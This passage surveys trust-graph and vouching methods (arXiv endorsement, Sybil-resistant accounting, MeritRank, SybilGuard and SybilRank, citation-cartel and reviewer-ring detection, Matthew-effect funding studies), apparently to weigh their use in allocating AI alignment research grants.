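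The endorsement rule has also drawn complaints from people without connections. *Open Letter* (2026) comes from an independent researcher who wrote to arXiv's support staff that January to argue that the rule puts some groups at a structural disadvantage. The researcher proposed a provisional route in which arXiv's own staff could review a first submission, then disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". One letter gives only one side of a dispute and cannot show how many good papers the rule keeps out. The proposal would still help in the hardest case, an able newcomer whom no established author knows, but it would add work for an already busy staff.

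### Vouching without chains

arXiv uses one-step vouching: an endorsement lets someone submit papers but does not let them endorse anyone else. To become an endorser, they need a certain number of papers in the subject, all submitted between three months and five years earlier. On Advogato, by contrast, a newly certified member could help to get others certified straight away.

Limiting vouching to one step keeps mistakes from compounding. Suppose a funder trusts 30 people, and each vouches for five others. If a tenth of their choices are unsuitable, they admit 150 people, of whom 15 are unsuitable. Suppose those 150 each vouch for five more. If suitable people err at the same rate and unsuitable people vouch only for other unsuitable people, about 143 of the next 750 are unsuitable, or 19 per cent. In a third round the share reaches 27 per cent.

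The second round also brings in about 607 suitable people whom a one-step rule would have excluded. One step is enough for arXiv because it has a very large pool of endorsers. It sets the paper requirement low enough that most scientists who have been active for a few years should qualify. A funder with 30 seeds that stopped after one step would exclude almost everyone outside its immediate circle.

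arXiv's method has several other features that would suit a grant programme. An endorsement covers one subject area, so a physicist cannot use a record in physics to vouch for an economist. The author starts the process by sending the endorser a code, so nobody can attach unwanted endorsements to a stranger. A second endorsement in the same category adds nothing, which means that well-known people gain no advantage by collecting them. Endorsers can also tell arXiv privately that they do not wish to endorse someone, and arXiv records this as a negative vote, which EigenTrust cannot do.

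The main weakness is that arXiv sets no fixed limit on how many people one endorser can admit. Advogato's capacities would have stopped a careless member after a certain number, whereas arXiv has to notice the problem and suspend the endorser. The five-year window removes endorsers who have stopped publishing, but endorsers qualify by their number of papers, and language models have made papers much easier to produce. Someone who got enough machine-written papers past the moderators could qualify as an endorser after three months and begin admitting others.

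## Tribler and SybilGuard: two attempts to limit fake identities

Tribler is a file-sharing program from Delft University of Technology whose users upload pieces of files to one another. arXiv staff can step in when an endorser admits too many bad authors, but Tribler has no such staff and no central server to keep accounts. Each user's program decides whom to serve, and because many people would rather download than upload, it has to identify those who have contributed. Most pairs of users have never dealt with each other, so Tribler's designers wanted trust to pass along chains. If Boris has uploaded a lot to Ana, her program should give some credit to people who have uploaded a lot to Boris.

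*Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (Seuken and Parkes, 2014) reports that the designers were already trying to protect this kind of system from fake identities in 2007, and shows why it was so difficult.

### Three invented helpers

In the paper's main example, Boris has exchanged 10 units of work with Ana, so her program gives some weight to his reports about other users. He creates three fake users and reports that each has uploaded 10 units to him. Ana's program raises their scores, and they download from her. When they have used up their credit, Boris can create more fake users without uploading anything else. Ana cannot check his reports, because uploads are private and Boris controls the only other witnesses.

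The attack works even against Drop-Edge, a rule that Seuken and Parkes designed to remove any reason to lie. Drop-Edge ignores reports from anyone who is currently asking Ana for a download, then scores each person by maximum flow, the calculation that Advogato used. No fake can score more than the 10 units that Boris uploaded to Ana. But the program calculates each person's flow separately, so the same 10 units count again for every fake, and 100 fakes can claim up to 1,000 units between them. Advogato calculated a single flow for all its members, so Boris's fakes would have had to share his 10 units.

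### What the theorems rule out

A score is Sybil-proof if nobody can gain by adding fake identities. In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no score can be Sybil-proof if it depends only on the pattern of links between identities. An attacker could build a copy of the entire network from fake accounts, and one of the fakes would have the same position in the copy as the most trusted person has in the original. Such a score would have to rate them equally.

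Scores computed from one person's viewpoint can avoid this problem. Ana is in the original network, and her trust can reach the copy only through a link from a real person. Cheng and Friedman found conditions under which such scores are Sybil-proof. EigenTrust's seeds have a similar effect on a global score, because the calculation treats them differently from everyone else. The theorem therefore does not apply to EigenTrust, but Traupman's simulated marketplace showed that EigenTrust is still not Sybil-proof.

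Cheng and Friedman asked only whether an attacker could use fakes to raise his own score or overtake somebody else. Maximum flow from Ana's viewpoint prevents both, yet Boris's helpers can still exploit it. Seuken and Parkes (2011) explain why in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*. Someone who creates fake web pages only wants his real page to rise in the search results, whereas in a file-sharing network each fake can spend its own score.

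The 2014 theorems cover this harder case. They concern rules with three properties:

- People with no recorded exchanges do not affect anyone else's score.
- From Ana's viewpoint, only a person's links matter, not their name.
- Nobody can gain by misreporting their own exchanges.

Seuken and Parkes also assume that Ana always serves whoever has the highest score. They call transitive trust strong if Boris can do enough work for Ana that she will serve every newcomer he vouches for, however many there are. They prove that any rule with strong transitive trust and the three properties allows a strongly beneficial Sybil attack, in which the ratio of the attacker's gain to the work he puts in has no upper limit.

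To prove this, suppose Boris vouches for 50 real newcomers and Ana serves them all. If he invents 50 people and files the same reports about them, the graph is identical except for the names, so Ana must serve the fakes too. The work it took to earn her trust stays the same however many fakes he adds, but his gain increases with each one.

Weak transitive trust requires only that Boris can get one newcomer served. Seuken and Parkes constructed a rule that meets this condition and prevents unlimited gains by limiting how much trust Boris can pass on. Each time Ana serves someone because of his reports, her program reduces that amount. They also proved that some smaller gain always remains possible under weak transitive trust and the three properties, so a designer who wants to remove it has to give up at least one of these conditions, as the following versions show.

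| Rule | Whom Boris can vouch for | Can he report honestly without losing by it? | What he can gain from fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-Edge | Any number of newcomers | Yes | No limit |
| Drop-Edge with a budget | As many as his own work covers | Yes | A limited amount |
| Drop-Edge with a charge | As many as his own work covers | No, because their downloads lower his score | Nothing overall |
| The same score for everyone | Nobody | Yes | Nothing |

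A funder could copy the budget by limiting how much support each reviewer can give. But copying the charge would be a mistake if reviewers also apply for grants, because recommending a good student would reduce their own chances. EigenTrust has a mild form of this problem, as its four-person example showed.

Another solution that Seuken and Parkes describe is to make people liable for those they vouch for. In a credit network, Boris promises to repay whatever Clara takes. If Boris invented Clara, he has to repay whatever he took in her name, so he gains nothing. This requires people to already trust one another enough to accept such promises. It also requires a clear way to tell whether somebody has repaid, which research grants rarely offer.

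### The Delft correction

Seven years later, researchers at Delft found an error in the theorem that Seuken and Parkes had published in 2011. That version assumed only that one favourable report could raise one newcomer's score. It counted no work against Boris's gain from the attack, because the fake had done none. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, argue that the real work Boris did to earn Ana's trust should count. Once they included it, the example no longer proved that his gain was unlimited. Seuken and Parkes agreed.

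The impossibility result holds again under the stricter assumption that adding a second helper never lowers the first one's score. Boris can then add any number of helpers side by side for a fixed amount of work. A similar result holds for a chain in which each fake vouches for the next, if scores do not shrink along the chain. The 2014 theorem still holds after the correction because its proof already included Boris's initial work and allowed any number of fakes.

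Stannat and colleagues then worked out what a rule needs to prevent unlimited gains. Trust must reach people only through a chain of real links, and no one's score can exceed the weakest link in the chain. Any number of helpers side by side must share what a single helper would have received, and scores along a chain must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Several chains leading to the same person may not count for more together than they would separately.

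The paper acknowledges that these limits will also give some honest people lower scores than they deserve. The guarantee is also loose, since a rule passes even if an attacker gets back 100 times what he puts in, as long as the ratio cannot grow without limit. This may be good enough for a file-sharing network, where the attacker has to keep uploading, but a funder who pays out a fixed budget once a year could lose most of it to an attack that stays within the theorem's limit.

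### MeritRank

MeritRank, also from Delft, tries to reduce the gain to a tolerable level instead of eliminating it. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, start with random walks from a seed and divide each person's trust among the people they endorse, as EigenTrust does. They then make trust decay in three ways:

- **Transitivity decay** ends the walk with a fixed probability at each step, so it works like the restart probability.
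- **Connectivity decay** reduces a person's score if nearly all the walks that reach them pass through the same intermediary.
- **Epoch decay** reduces the value of older contributions at regular intervals.

Transitivity decay gives each walk a fixed chance of ending at every step, which limits what an attacker can collect through a long chain of fakes. If that chance is 20 per cent, even an endless chain can collect at most four times the score of the attacker at its head. At 40 per cent, the limit falls to one and a half times. But decay also reduces the trust that reaches honest people far from the seed. Raising the chance from 20 to 40 per cent cuts the share of walks that last at least three links from 51 to 22 per cent.

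Nasrulin and colleagues tested the method on 153 weeks of activity by 2,057 people on the forum of MakerDAO, an online organisation that manages a cryptocurrency. Likes, replies and votes counted as endorsements. Each week, the calculation started from the ten people with the highest scores. The test was severe because the attacker was one of the ten most trusted members, which is close to having a corrupt seed, and repeated the attack every week after the twentieth.

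Transitivity decay limited the attacker's gain, even as the number of fake identities grew, and connectivity decay reduced it further. Methods based on random walks resisted the attack better than maximum flow did. Epoch decay was also meant to reduce the attacker's gain, but he gained least when old contributions kept their full value. Discounting them gave more weight to recent contributions, and he could create new identities every week.

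This last result complicates Leighton's suggestion that Advogato's certificates should have expired, because expiry favours whoever can produce fresh endorsements most easily. Expiry is less risky if a funder has checked that all endorsers are real people, but an organised group could still renew its endorsements more reliably than busy researchers would.

Nasrulin and colleagues estimated how much accuracy each kind of decay lost by measuring how far it moved people's scores from their original values. They prefer connectivity decay because it moved scores less than transitivity decay did. However, the original scores were only counts of forum activity, so the comparison cannot show whether decay made the ranking better or worse at identifying useful contributors.

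Averages can also hide who loses. Connectivity decay penalises people who are connected to the seed only through one person. That could be a fake account Boris invented, but it could also be Clara, if Boris is the only researcher who knows her work. With a 50 per cent penalty, both lose half their score, while a researcher endorsed by three separate groups loses nothing. The rule therefore takes most from newcomers, whom a funder would probably want to protect.

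Hitting time, one of the methods in the comparison, may be more useful to a funder than the decays. It counts whether a walk reaches a person and ignores repeat visits. In the earlier four-person example, C raised its score from 0.34 to 0.40 by exchanging endorsements with an accomplice, because walks went back and forth between them. The chance that a walk from A reaches C at all is 0.72 with or without the accomplice. Hitting time therefore stops people from using fakes to raise their own scores, but the fakes still get scores and can apply for grants themselves.

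Tribler later used MeritRank on its real network. For *Sustainable Cooperation in Peer-To-Peer Networks* (2023), Nasrulin, Chotkan and Pouwelse collected a year of exchanges among 27,259 users. Half of them had dealt with at most one other user, and the largest connected group had 7,382 members. On average, a user's program could rank only 600 to 1,000 others, or at most 4 per cent of the network, and it treated everyone else as a stranger, however much they had uploaded.

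The Tribler figures measure coverage. To test resistance to attack, Nasrulin and colleagues simulated a network of 7,518 Bitcoin computers. Fakes that only vouched for the attacker gained nothing. When the fakes also vouched for one another and maintained their own connections, the attacker and fakes together ranked 12 per cent higher, on average, than they deserved. This gain is modest given the large network of fake computers required, but in a grant round it could easily move someone above the funding cutoff.

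### SybilGuard: counting attack edges

Tribler's users start as strangers and earn trust by uploading. SybilGuard, first presented in 2006, starts from existing friendships. An attacker can easily create a million accounts but has to win the trust of real people one at a time (Yu, Kaminsky et al., 2008). Each person he deceives adds one attack edge to the graph. However many fakes he creates, they all connect to the honest part of the network through those few edges.

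SybilGuard uses this bottleneck in four steps:

1. Pairs of users who trust each other, such as colleagues or relatives, exchange a secret key outside the system, for instance by phone.
2. Each user's computer randomly fixes which link a route will leave by, depending on which link it arrived by.
3. From each user, a route of a fixed length sets out along every link.
4. Ana accepts Clara if at least half of Ana's routes cross one of Clara's.

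Two honest users' routes will very probably cross if they are long enough. Because attack edges are rare, most of Ana's routes never enter the fake region. A fake's route can cross them only by coming out through an attack edge, and all routes that come out through the same edge in the same direction then follow the same path. Ana's computer accepts only one identity for each position along that path. With g attack edges and routes of w steps,

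number of fakes accepted ≤ g × w

In a simulated network of a million people, w was about 2,000. Ten attack edges could therefore let in up to 20,000 fake identities, or 2 per cent of the network, even if the attacker had created billions.

Later designs reduced the damage from each attack edge. SybilLimit cut the number of fake identities per edge from w to roughly the logarithm of the network's size, according to *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense*, a survey by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, by Tran, Min and colleagues, describes a system that limits false votes on online content to one per attack edge.

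All these limits depend on attack edges being hard to get. *Íntegro* (2017), which describes a later detection system, points out that attackers on social networks can easily befriend many real users. Endorsing someone's research should take more thought than accepting a friend request, so attack edges would probably be rarer in a grant system, although the fake Richard Stallman on Advogato had 288.

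### Tuenti and Renren

SybilRank adapts the idea for a company that can see its whole network. It starts short random walks from several trusted users and gives each account a score based on how often walks reach it, divided by its number of friends. Without that division, an account could score well just by having many friends. The accounts with the lowest scores are the most likely to be fake.

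*Aiding the detection of fake accounts in large scale social online services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial of SybilRank at Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain. About 90 per cent of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most suspicious deserved suspension. When staff followed up users' complaints, only about 5 per cent of the accounts they inspected were fake. Tuenti had about 11 million users, according to Blogthinkbig's *Social networking holds the key to preventing dangerous Sybil attacks*, so SybilRank had narrowed the search to less than 2 per cent of accounts.

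This is strong evidence that the approach can save staff a lot of time on a real network. Alvisi and colleagues note that SybilRank missed some fakes, but that Tuenti kept the number confidential. Boshmaf (2016) reports that Íntegro, which also predicts which real users are likely to accept fakes as friends, was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank when Tuenti deployed it.

The attackers whom SybilRank caught at Tuenti had built large clusters of fakes with few links to real people, as the theory assumes. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014) studied accounts that Renren, a Chinese social network, had identified as fake. By contrast, according to Alvisi and colleagues, most of these fakes were isolated, each with many links to real users and few to other fakes.

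Alvisi and colleagues simulated this simpler attack on a sample of the Facebook network and measured how often each of five methods ranked a random honest user above a random fake. All five did worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. SybilLimit scored 45 per cent, SybilGuard 44 per cent and the survey's own preferred method 37 per cent.

A much cruder check worked well on Renren. Yang and colleagues flagged accounts if other users had refused more than half their friend requests and hardly any of their friends knew one another. This caught over 98 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5 per cent of real users. An attacker could evade it by sending requests to his own fakes, but Alvisi and colleagues calculate that he would need about eight such links for every real friend. That would produce the dense clusters that random walks are good at finding. *Friend or Faux*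 (2020) describes a later Facebook system, SybilEdge, that also uses responses to friend requests and can identify new fakes after only a few requests.

The equivalent for a trust graph would be to record refusals as well as endorsements. Two endorsements mean more if Clara asked two people than if she asked 50. But a funder that treated silence as refusal would penalise independent researchers, who often have to ask strangers.

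### Honest groups that look fake

Most social networks consist of close-knit communities with fewer links between them, but SybilGuard and its successors assume that honest people form one well-connected network. A group led by Bimal Viswanath showed in 2010 that these methods amount to community detection, as Alvisi and colleagues explain in their survey. The methods identify the community around the person doing the checking and rank everyone else lower, whether they are fake or belong to another community.

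Suppose 40 theorists with an unfashionable approach to alignment endorse one another, and only three people in the rest of the field endorse any of them. An attacker with 40 fake accounts and three attack edges in similar places could produce the same graph. No calculation that uses only the links and the seeds can accept the theorists and reject the fakes. A defence against Sybil attacks can therefore cause insularity. The university group in the Maze file-sharing data had the same problem.

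Preparing the data can exclude even more people. Methods like SybilLimit work best if the operator first removes everyone with fewer than five links, and repeats this until everyone left has at least five. The method treats everyone removed as fake. In a network of messages between Wikipedia users, this removed more than 85 per cent of people. In a network of 718,115 computer scientists linked by joint papers, it removed 73 per cent, and SybilLimit still performed poorly on the rest. A rule that ignored alignment researchers with fewer than five endorsements would probably exclude most newcomers before the calculation began.

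Alvisi and colleagues conclude that designers should stop trying to classify the whole network and instead use personalised scores to list trustworthy people near a given user. They prove that, from most starting points in a close-knit community, their method finds nearly all the community's members and lets in few outsiders. But the outsiders include honest people in other communities, so a funder who used such a list to award grants would give nearly all the money to the community where the list started.

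The SybilRank paper proposes placing seeds in several communities and combining the results. A funder could choose seeds from interpretability, AI control, theory and AI ethics, so that each group had a direct source of trust. This looks like the best remedy these methods offer for insularity, but the funder can only choose seeds from communities it knows about. A badly placed seed can also do a lot of harm, because a seed with links to fakes may pass so much trust to a few of them that they reach the top of the combined ranking.

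### Checking people by name

Much of this work tries to do without a central authority. Nasrulin and colleagues conjecture that a reputation system can have only two of three properties: measuring any kind of contribution, working without trusted parties, and resisting Sybil attacks. Yu and colleagues say that an authority that checked official identity documents could easily control Sybil attacks. They looked for an alternative because people around the world might not agree on one authority, attackers could target it, and asking for documents might drive users away.

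These objections are much weaker for an alignment funder, which already decides who gets the money and has to know whom it is paying. The field is also small, with roughly 1,100 full-time workers by the published estimate. If a check took 15 minutes, staff could verify 60 grant winners in 15 hours, and all 800 applicants to a round like the Alignment Project's in 200 hours. They would also need to verify endorsers, since fake endorsers can promote a real applicant. Gitcoin, which runs online funding rounds open to far more people, has had to use automated identity checks instead.

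Some alignment researchers write under pseudonyms and may not want to reveal their names. A funder could verify their identities privately and show only the pseudonyms in the graph. This would prevent one person from holding several accounts, but researchers would have to trust the funder to keep the list of names confidential.

A funder that knows everyone in the graph is a separate real person has less reason to use the defences that hurt honest outsiders. It can include people with one or two endorsements, drop the penalty for depending on a single supporter, and let trust travel further from the seeds. It should still limit how much trust each person can give, because a real researcher can vouch for 20 friends who do weak research as easily as for 20 fakes. SybilGuard would not catch those endorsements, because it treats a careless endorsement of a real person as an ordinary honest link.

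## Citations and early grants: how established researchers stay ahead

Checking identities keeps fake people out of a trust graph, but it doesn't reduce the advantage of researchers who are already well known. The best evidence on that advantage comes from ordinary science, where authors endorse one another's papers by citing them. Citations form the largest endorsement network in science. In *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*, Mohasel Arjomandi (2026) used an open collection of 1.96 billion citations.

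A citation is a vague endorsement, however. *Trust-Aware Citation Cartel Ranking in Scholarly Knowledge Graphs* (2026) used a language model to sort about 2 million citations by purpose. The model classed 57 per cent as background and 37 per cent as references to a method. Only 1 per cent clearly supported the cited work, and fewer than 0.2 per cent criticised it. A high citation count therefore shows that other authors found a paper useful or familiar, but is much weaker evidence that they thought it was right.

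### PageRank over papers and authors

A plain count gives every citation the same weight. PageRank gives more weight to citations from papers that are themselves well cited, using the same calculation that ranks web pages:

R(v) = (1 − c) + c Σ R(w) / d(w)

R(v) is the score of paper v. The sum covers every paper w that cites v, and d(w) is the number of works w cites. With the usual restart probability of 0.15, c is 0.85.

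On this scale, an uncited paper scores 0.15. If it has 30 references, it passes 0.85 × 0.15 / 30 = 0.00425 to each work it cites. A paper with a score of 3 and 30 references passes on 0.085 to each. One citation from the second paper is worth 20 from papers like the first, so an author can't gain much by getting obscure papers to cite her.

PageRank also strengthens the advantage of established work. References point to earlier work, so a random walk along them drifts towards older papers, and a new paper has had little time to attract citations from important ones. *Power-law hypothesis and (un)fairness of PageRank on undirected multi-type PAMs* (Borgs, Henning and colleagues, 2026) describes a related result about networks in which newcomers link to existing members and prefer popular ones. In these networks, PageRank scores are more unequal at the top than counts of incoming links. Replacing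 citation counts with PageRank could therefore entrench established work further.

To rank authors, a program must turn links between papers into links between people. Spanakis, Alexandrou and Spinellis (2026), in *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals*, divided each citation equally among all pairs of citing and cited authors. If a paper with three authors cites one with four, each of the 12 pairs gets a twelfth of a citation, so large teams gain nothing from their size. But two authors can cite each other for decades, which creates the loops that collusion rings exploit. Such loops are rare between papers, because one paper normally appears before the other.

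Spanakis and colleagues compared 9,431 pairs of authors with similar recent citation records. One author in each pair published mostly in low-impact journals and the other in high-impact ones. The high-impact group's average score on eigenvector centrality, a close relative of PageRank, was 13 times that of the low-impact group, so the network measure captured something that citation counts missed. It may have captured prestige more than quality, though. The researchers had sorted the journals using a similar network measure, which made a large gap likely.

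### Winning by a narrow margin

Researchers who win grant after grant may be better than their peers, or they may be benefiting from the Matthew effect, the tendency of early success to bring more success regardless of merit. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) presents a way to separate these explanations.

One study examined the main Dutch grant programme for young scientists, which ranked recent PhDs and gave €250,000 to everyone above a fixed threshold. Applicants just above and just below it had almost the same review scores, so luck largely decided which of them won. Any large difference in their later careers probably came from the grant.

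| Later outcome | Just above the threshold | Just below |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Became a full professor | 28% | 19% |

Four years after the competition, the narrow winners had received about €40,000 more from four major grant schemes than the narrow losers. After eight years the gap was about €180,000, not counting the original grant, and the winners had received more than twice as much later funding as the losers.

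Part of the gap arose because some losers stopped applying. Bol and colleagues call this part substantial, and the percentages in the table allow a rough estimate. Among those who applied for a mid-career grant, about 44 per cent of the earlier winners succeeded, compared with 25 per cent of the earlier losers. If the losers had applied as often as the winners but kept their own success rate, about 15 per cent of all the losers would have won instead of 10, closing three-tenths of the gap. If the extra applications had succeeded at the winners' rate, they would have closed about half of it. The true figure is uncertain because those who gave up might have done better or worse than those who tried again.

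Winners just above the funding threshold did not have clearly more publications or citations than applicants just below it. The grant therefore doesn't seem to have made the winners' research measurably better, although it may have given them time to write better proposals. Reviewers may also have treated the first grant as evidence of ability.

A later study from the Research on Research Institute in London, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, repeated the test with six funders in Europe and North America and found a much smaller effect. Near the threshold, 20 per cent of early winners later won another grant, compared with 18 per cent of early losers, and the study estimated about a 9 per cent chance that the winners had no real advantage. A statistical model covering all 109,624 applications gave firmer evidence that earlier winners apply more often, but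 no consistent sign that reviewers scored them higher.

Public reviewers of that study found its evidence for the Matthew effect strong, but noted that the study tracked people only when they reapplied to the same funder. The effect faded in American biomedical research. *Early-career setback and future career impact* found that applicants who narrowly missed a grant from the National Institutes of Health received $0.29 million less per person from the agency than narrow winners over the next five years, but about as much over the five years after that. The Dutch result therefore looks like a severe case. The most consistent finding is that rejection discourages people from applying, and a scoring formula cannot help people who have stopped applying.

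A large gap between winners and losers would not prove that a funder was choosing badly. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* points out that some repeated success is appropriate because researchers differ in quality. The gap in the Dutch case is a problem because the narrow winners barely differed from the losers.

### After a star's death

Established researchers can also hold back others without competing for the same grant. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied how biomedical research fields changed after 452 eminent scientists ("stars") died while still active. They compared 3,076 small fields that had lost a star with 31,142 similar fields whose star was still alive. They defined the fields by subject keywords and the wording of papers, so a field could include people who had never worked with the star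 or cited her.

After a star researcher died, their former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the field than expected, while non-collaborators published 8.6 per cent more. After five years, the increase from non-collaborators had fully made up for the collaborators' decline.

The new papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Non-collaborators published about 38 per cent more papers that ranked in the top 1 per cent by citations, but no more that ranked in the bottom quarter. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the field before. They worked on its central topics but tended not to cite its existing literature.

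Few of the stars had formal power to keep outsiders out of their fields. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on National Institutes of Health review panels, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The increase after a star's death was about 13 per cent where the star's citation record was above average and 4 per cent where it was not, which fits that explanation but does not prove it. Close-knit groups of collaborators also seemed able to keep outsiders away after the star's death.

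Deaths allow a good test because their timing usually has little to do with the state of a field. In biomedicine, outsiders who didn't build on a field's literature wrote many of the most-cited new papers. A trust graph would be likely to miss such people, because they will have few endorsements from the field's leaders, and a calculation that starts from those leaders will give them low scores. The results may not apply to alignment research, which is younger and much smaller than biomedicine.

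### Minorities under PageRank

An outsider may also belong to a smaller group whose members mostly endorse one another. Whether such a group loses rank depends on how strongly people prefer members of their own group.

Borgs and colleagues analyse a network that people join one at a time. Each newcomer connects to existing members, preferring those with many connections and those in the newcomer's own group. Their equations give the following results for a minority of 20 per cent of the population.

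| Preference for one's own group over the other | Minority's share of all connections |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (people prefer the other group) | 40.8% |
| 1 to 1 (no preference) | 20.0% |
| 4 to 1 | 16.2% |
| 9 to 1 | 17.5% |
| Complete separation | 20.0% |

A moderate preference for one's own group hurts the minority most. Minority newcomers still connect to the majority because many of the popular people belong to it, but majority newcomers seldom connect to the minority. As the preference grows stronger, minority members connect more with one another and their share recovers. *Minorities in networks and algorithms* (2022) describes the same fall and recovery. The recovery would not help much in a grant system, because if the groups separated completely, trust that started from majority seeds would never reach the minority.

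The disadvantage is greater at the top of the ranking. Borgs and colleagues prove that, as PageRank scores rise, the number of people with those scores can fall faster in one group than in the other. With a preference of 4 to 1, the ratio of minority to majority members falls about fivefold for each tenfold increase in score. A funder who supports only the highest scorers would therefore exclude far more of the minority than its share of connections suggests.

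Links in this model run both ways, whereas an endorsement runs from one person to another. *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (2021) examines one-way links and finds that the majority's linking habits matter most. Under PageRank, the minority's share of top positions falls below its share of the population if the majority mostly links to itself, matches it if the majority has no preference, and exceeds it if the majority prefers to link to the minority.

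When the majority favours its own members, minority members can regain some rank by linking more, especially to each other. A fraud detector could flag those links as a collusion ring.

### Citation cartels

Journals have a strong reason to seek citations, because many universities and funders judge researchers by where they publish. The Journal Impact Factor, which Clarivate calculates, divides the citations a journal receives in one year by the number of articles it published in the previous two. Some journals raise theirs through citation stacking, in which one journal cites another heavily. Clarivate withholds the impact factors of journals it catches and sometimes names both journals, so outsiders can test their own methods for detecting stacking against known cases.

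Mohasel Arjomandi tested CIDRE, the leading detector that uses open data, on 15 pairs that Clarivate had named, and it found none of them. Some publishers do not release their reference lists, which hid several donors completely, but CIDRE also missed two pairs with good data.

One pair was *Optik*, a large journal, and the much smaller *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics*. CIDRE correctly identified the citations from *Optik* to the smaller journal as excessive. They made up 83 per cent of the citations the smaller journal received, but less than 6 per cent of those *Optik* gave. CIDRE keeps a journal only if suspicious citations make up at least 15 per cent of those it gives or of those it receives, so it discarded *Optik*, and then the smaller journal, which no longer had a suspicious partner. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent for citations given merged 3,056 journals into a single group,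 and CIDRE still detected none of the pairs.

In the Maze file-sharing records, a colluder similarly rose in rank because of a tiny share of one seed's downloads. A detector that flags people who give most of their endorsements to each other would miss a famous researcher who gives a small share of his to a friend whose work is weak.

Mohasel Arjomandi then changed the method to look only at the citations each journal received. The new version flagged 10 of 28 journals (36 per cent) that Clarivate had listed for stacking, compared with 3.4 per cent of all journals. It flagged one of them, *Granular Computing*, in every year from 2016 to 2020, and Clarivate listed that journal in 2023. He also checked flags made up to 2023 against Clarivate's next two lists. The method had already flagged one of the six new cases, but six cases are too few to show much.

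The method flagged about 1,000 journals, only 10 of which Clarivate had listed. Some of the others may have cheated without getting caught, but many were probably flagged for innocent reasons, such as being one of two related journals from the same learned society. Mohasel Arjomandi recommends that experts review flagged journals, rather than treating a flag as proof of cheating. An alignment funder whose detector was equally imprecise would have to investigate many honest people for each ring it found.

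Individual authors also form closed circles. Spanakis and colleagues found that authors in low-impact journals cited their co-authors 6.7 times as often as their matched partners did, though the rates were only 0.4 and 0.06 per cent. Their detector flagged 277 authors with extreme patterns, nearly all from low-impact journals. Some of that skew is to be expected, because the researchers built the detector from the features that best separated the two groups. In the largest circle, which had 23 people, most citations went to a few central members, who did not return them equally. A rule that flagged only mutual endorsements could miss much of this.

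Cheap, careless schemes are easier to find. *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (2026) searched ResearchGate, a site where scientists share their work, for papers with identical reference lists and found 240 groups of authors whose papers matched. Someone who bought only a few citations might not stand out, and sellers could include an honest author in a reference list to make it look natural.

### Reviewer rings

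Computer science conferences face a more direct form of collusion. Many reviewers also submit papers. Before assigning papers, the conference asks reviewers to bid on the ones they want to review. Members of a collusion ring bid on one another's papers and then recommend accepting them. Some hide their connections or use duplicate accounts.

*On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested whether bids alone could expose a ring. It planted colluders in two sets of bids, one mostly real and taken from a 2021 conference, the other artificial. In its simulation, a positive bid doubled a reviewer's match score with a paper, so a ring could gain a lot by bidding.

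Even when ten colluders bid for every paper by the others, the group flagged by the best detector overlapped with the real ring by only 31 per cent on average. If a detector flagged ten people, that overlap would mean about five were in the ring. Rings that bid more cautiously escaped every detector, and their members were still assigned to review 30 per cent of one another's papers in one data set and 24 per cent in the other. Honest specialists also bid for one another's papers, because those are the papers they know how to judge.

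*CABAL* (2026), a simulation with AI agents as reviewers, reached a similar conclusion. The colluding reviewers shared expertise, so their bids looked like honest interest. The paper recommends acting against collusion before or during assignment instead of relying on detecting suspicious reviews afterwards.

In 2021, the large AI conference AAAI prevented any two people from reviewing each other's papers. Three people can still trade favours if Ana reviews Boris, Boris reviews Clara and Clara reviews Ana. Another method adds randomness, so that reviewers can't guarantee an assignment by bidding for a paper. Both methods work without accusing anyone, but they send some papers to reviewers who know the subject less well. A grant programme could more easily accept less knowledgeable reviewers for large awards, where a successful ring of colluding reviewers would take more money.

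### Remedies and their side effects

The simplest way to stop old endorsements from accumulating is to give them less weight as they age. The Journal Impact Factor uses a strict version, in which citations to articles more than two years old are not counted. Cheats adapted to this rule, and 99.5 per cent of *Optik*'s citations to its partner went to articles inside the two-year window. Discounting old endorsements can help newcomers compete with people who did their best work long ago, but it also helped the attacker in the MeritRank test.

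Comparing papers only with others from the same year is safer, because it corrects for age without discarding old links. Azoulay and colleagues compared citations this way to identify the top 1 per cent of papers from each year. A funder could likewise rank researchers against others who entered the field at about the same time. The ranking would be unreliable for the newest researchers, since one endorsement could move them a long way, and it would not help someone whose whole group has few links to the rest of the field.

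Hiding an applicant's past could reduce the influence of reputation. Bol and colleagues question whether reviewers should see information about earlier awards. In their Dutch data, earlier winners who applied again succeeded much more often, so hiding this information might have helped. The study of six funders found no consistent boost to earlier winners' review scores, which suggests that hiding past awards would have changed little there. A trust graph can't work on anonymous applications because its scores belong to named people, but a funder could ask reviewers to judge proposals without names and consult the graph afterwards. This would not stop a ring, because its members can tell one another which proposals are theirs.

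Under a partial lottery, a funder rejects the weak applications, funds the clearly outstanding ones and draws lots among those in between. This gives people with nearly equal scores the same chance, whether or not they are well known. The Dutch threshold already worked much like a lottery for applicants close to it, and the winners still ended up €180,000 ahead. Drawing lots would therefore make the initial choice fair but would not by itself stop the winners from getting further ahead afterwards. An openly announced lottery might do better than the Dutch scheme, because losers would know they had only been unlucky and reviewers would have less reason to admire the winners.

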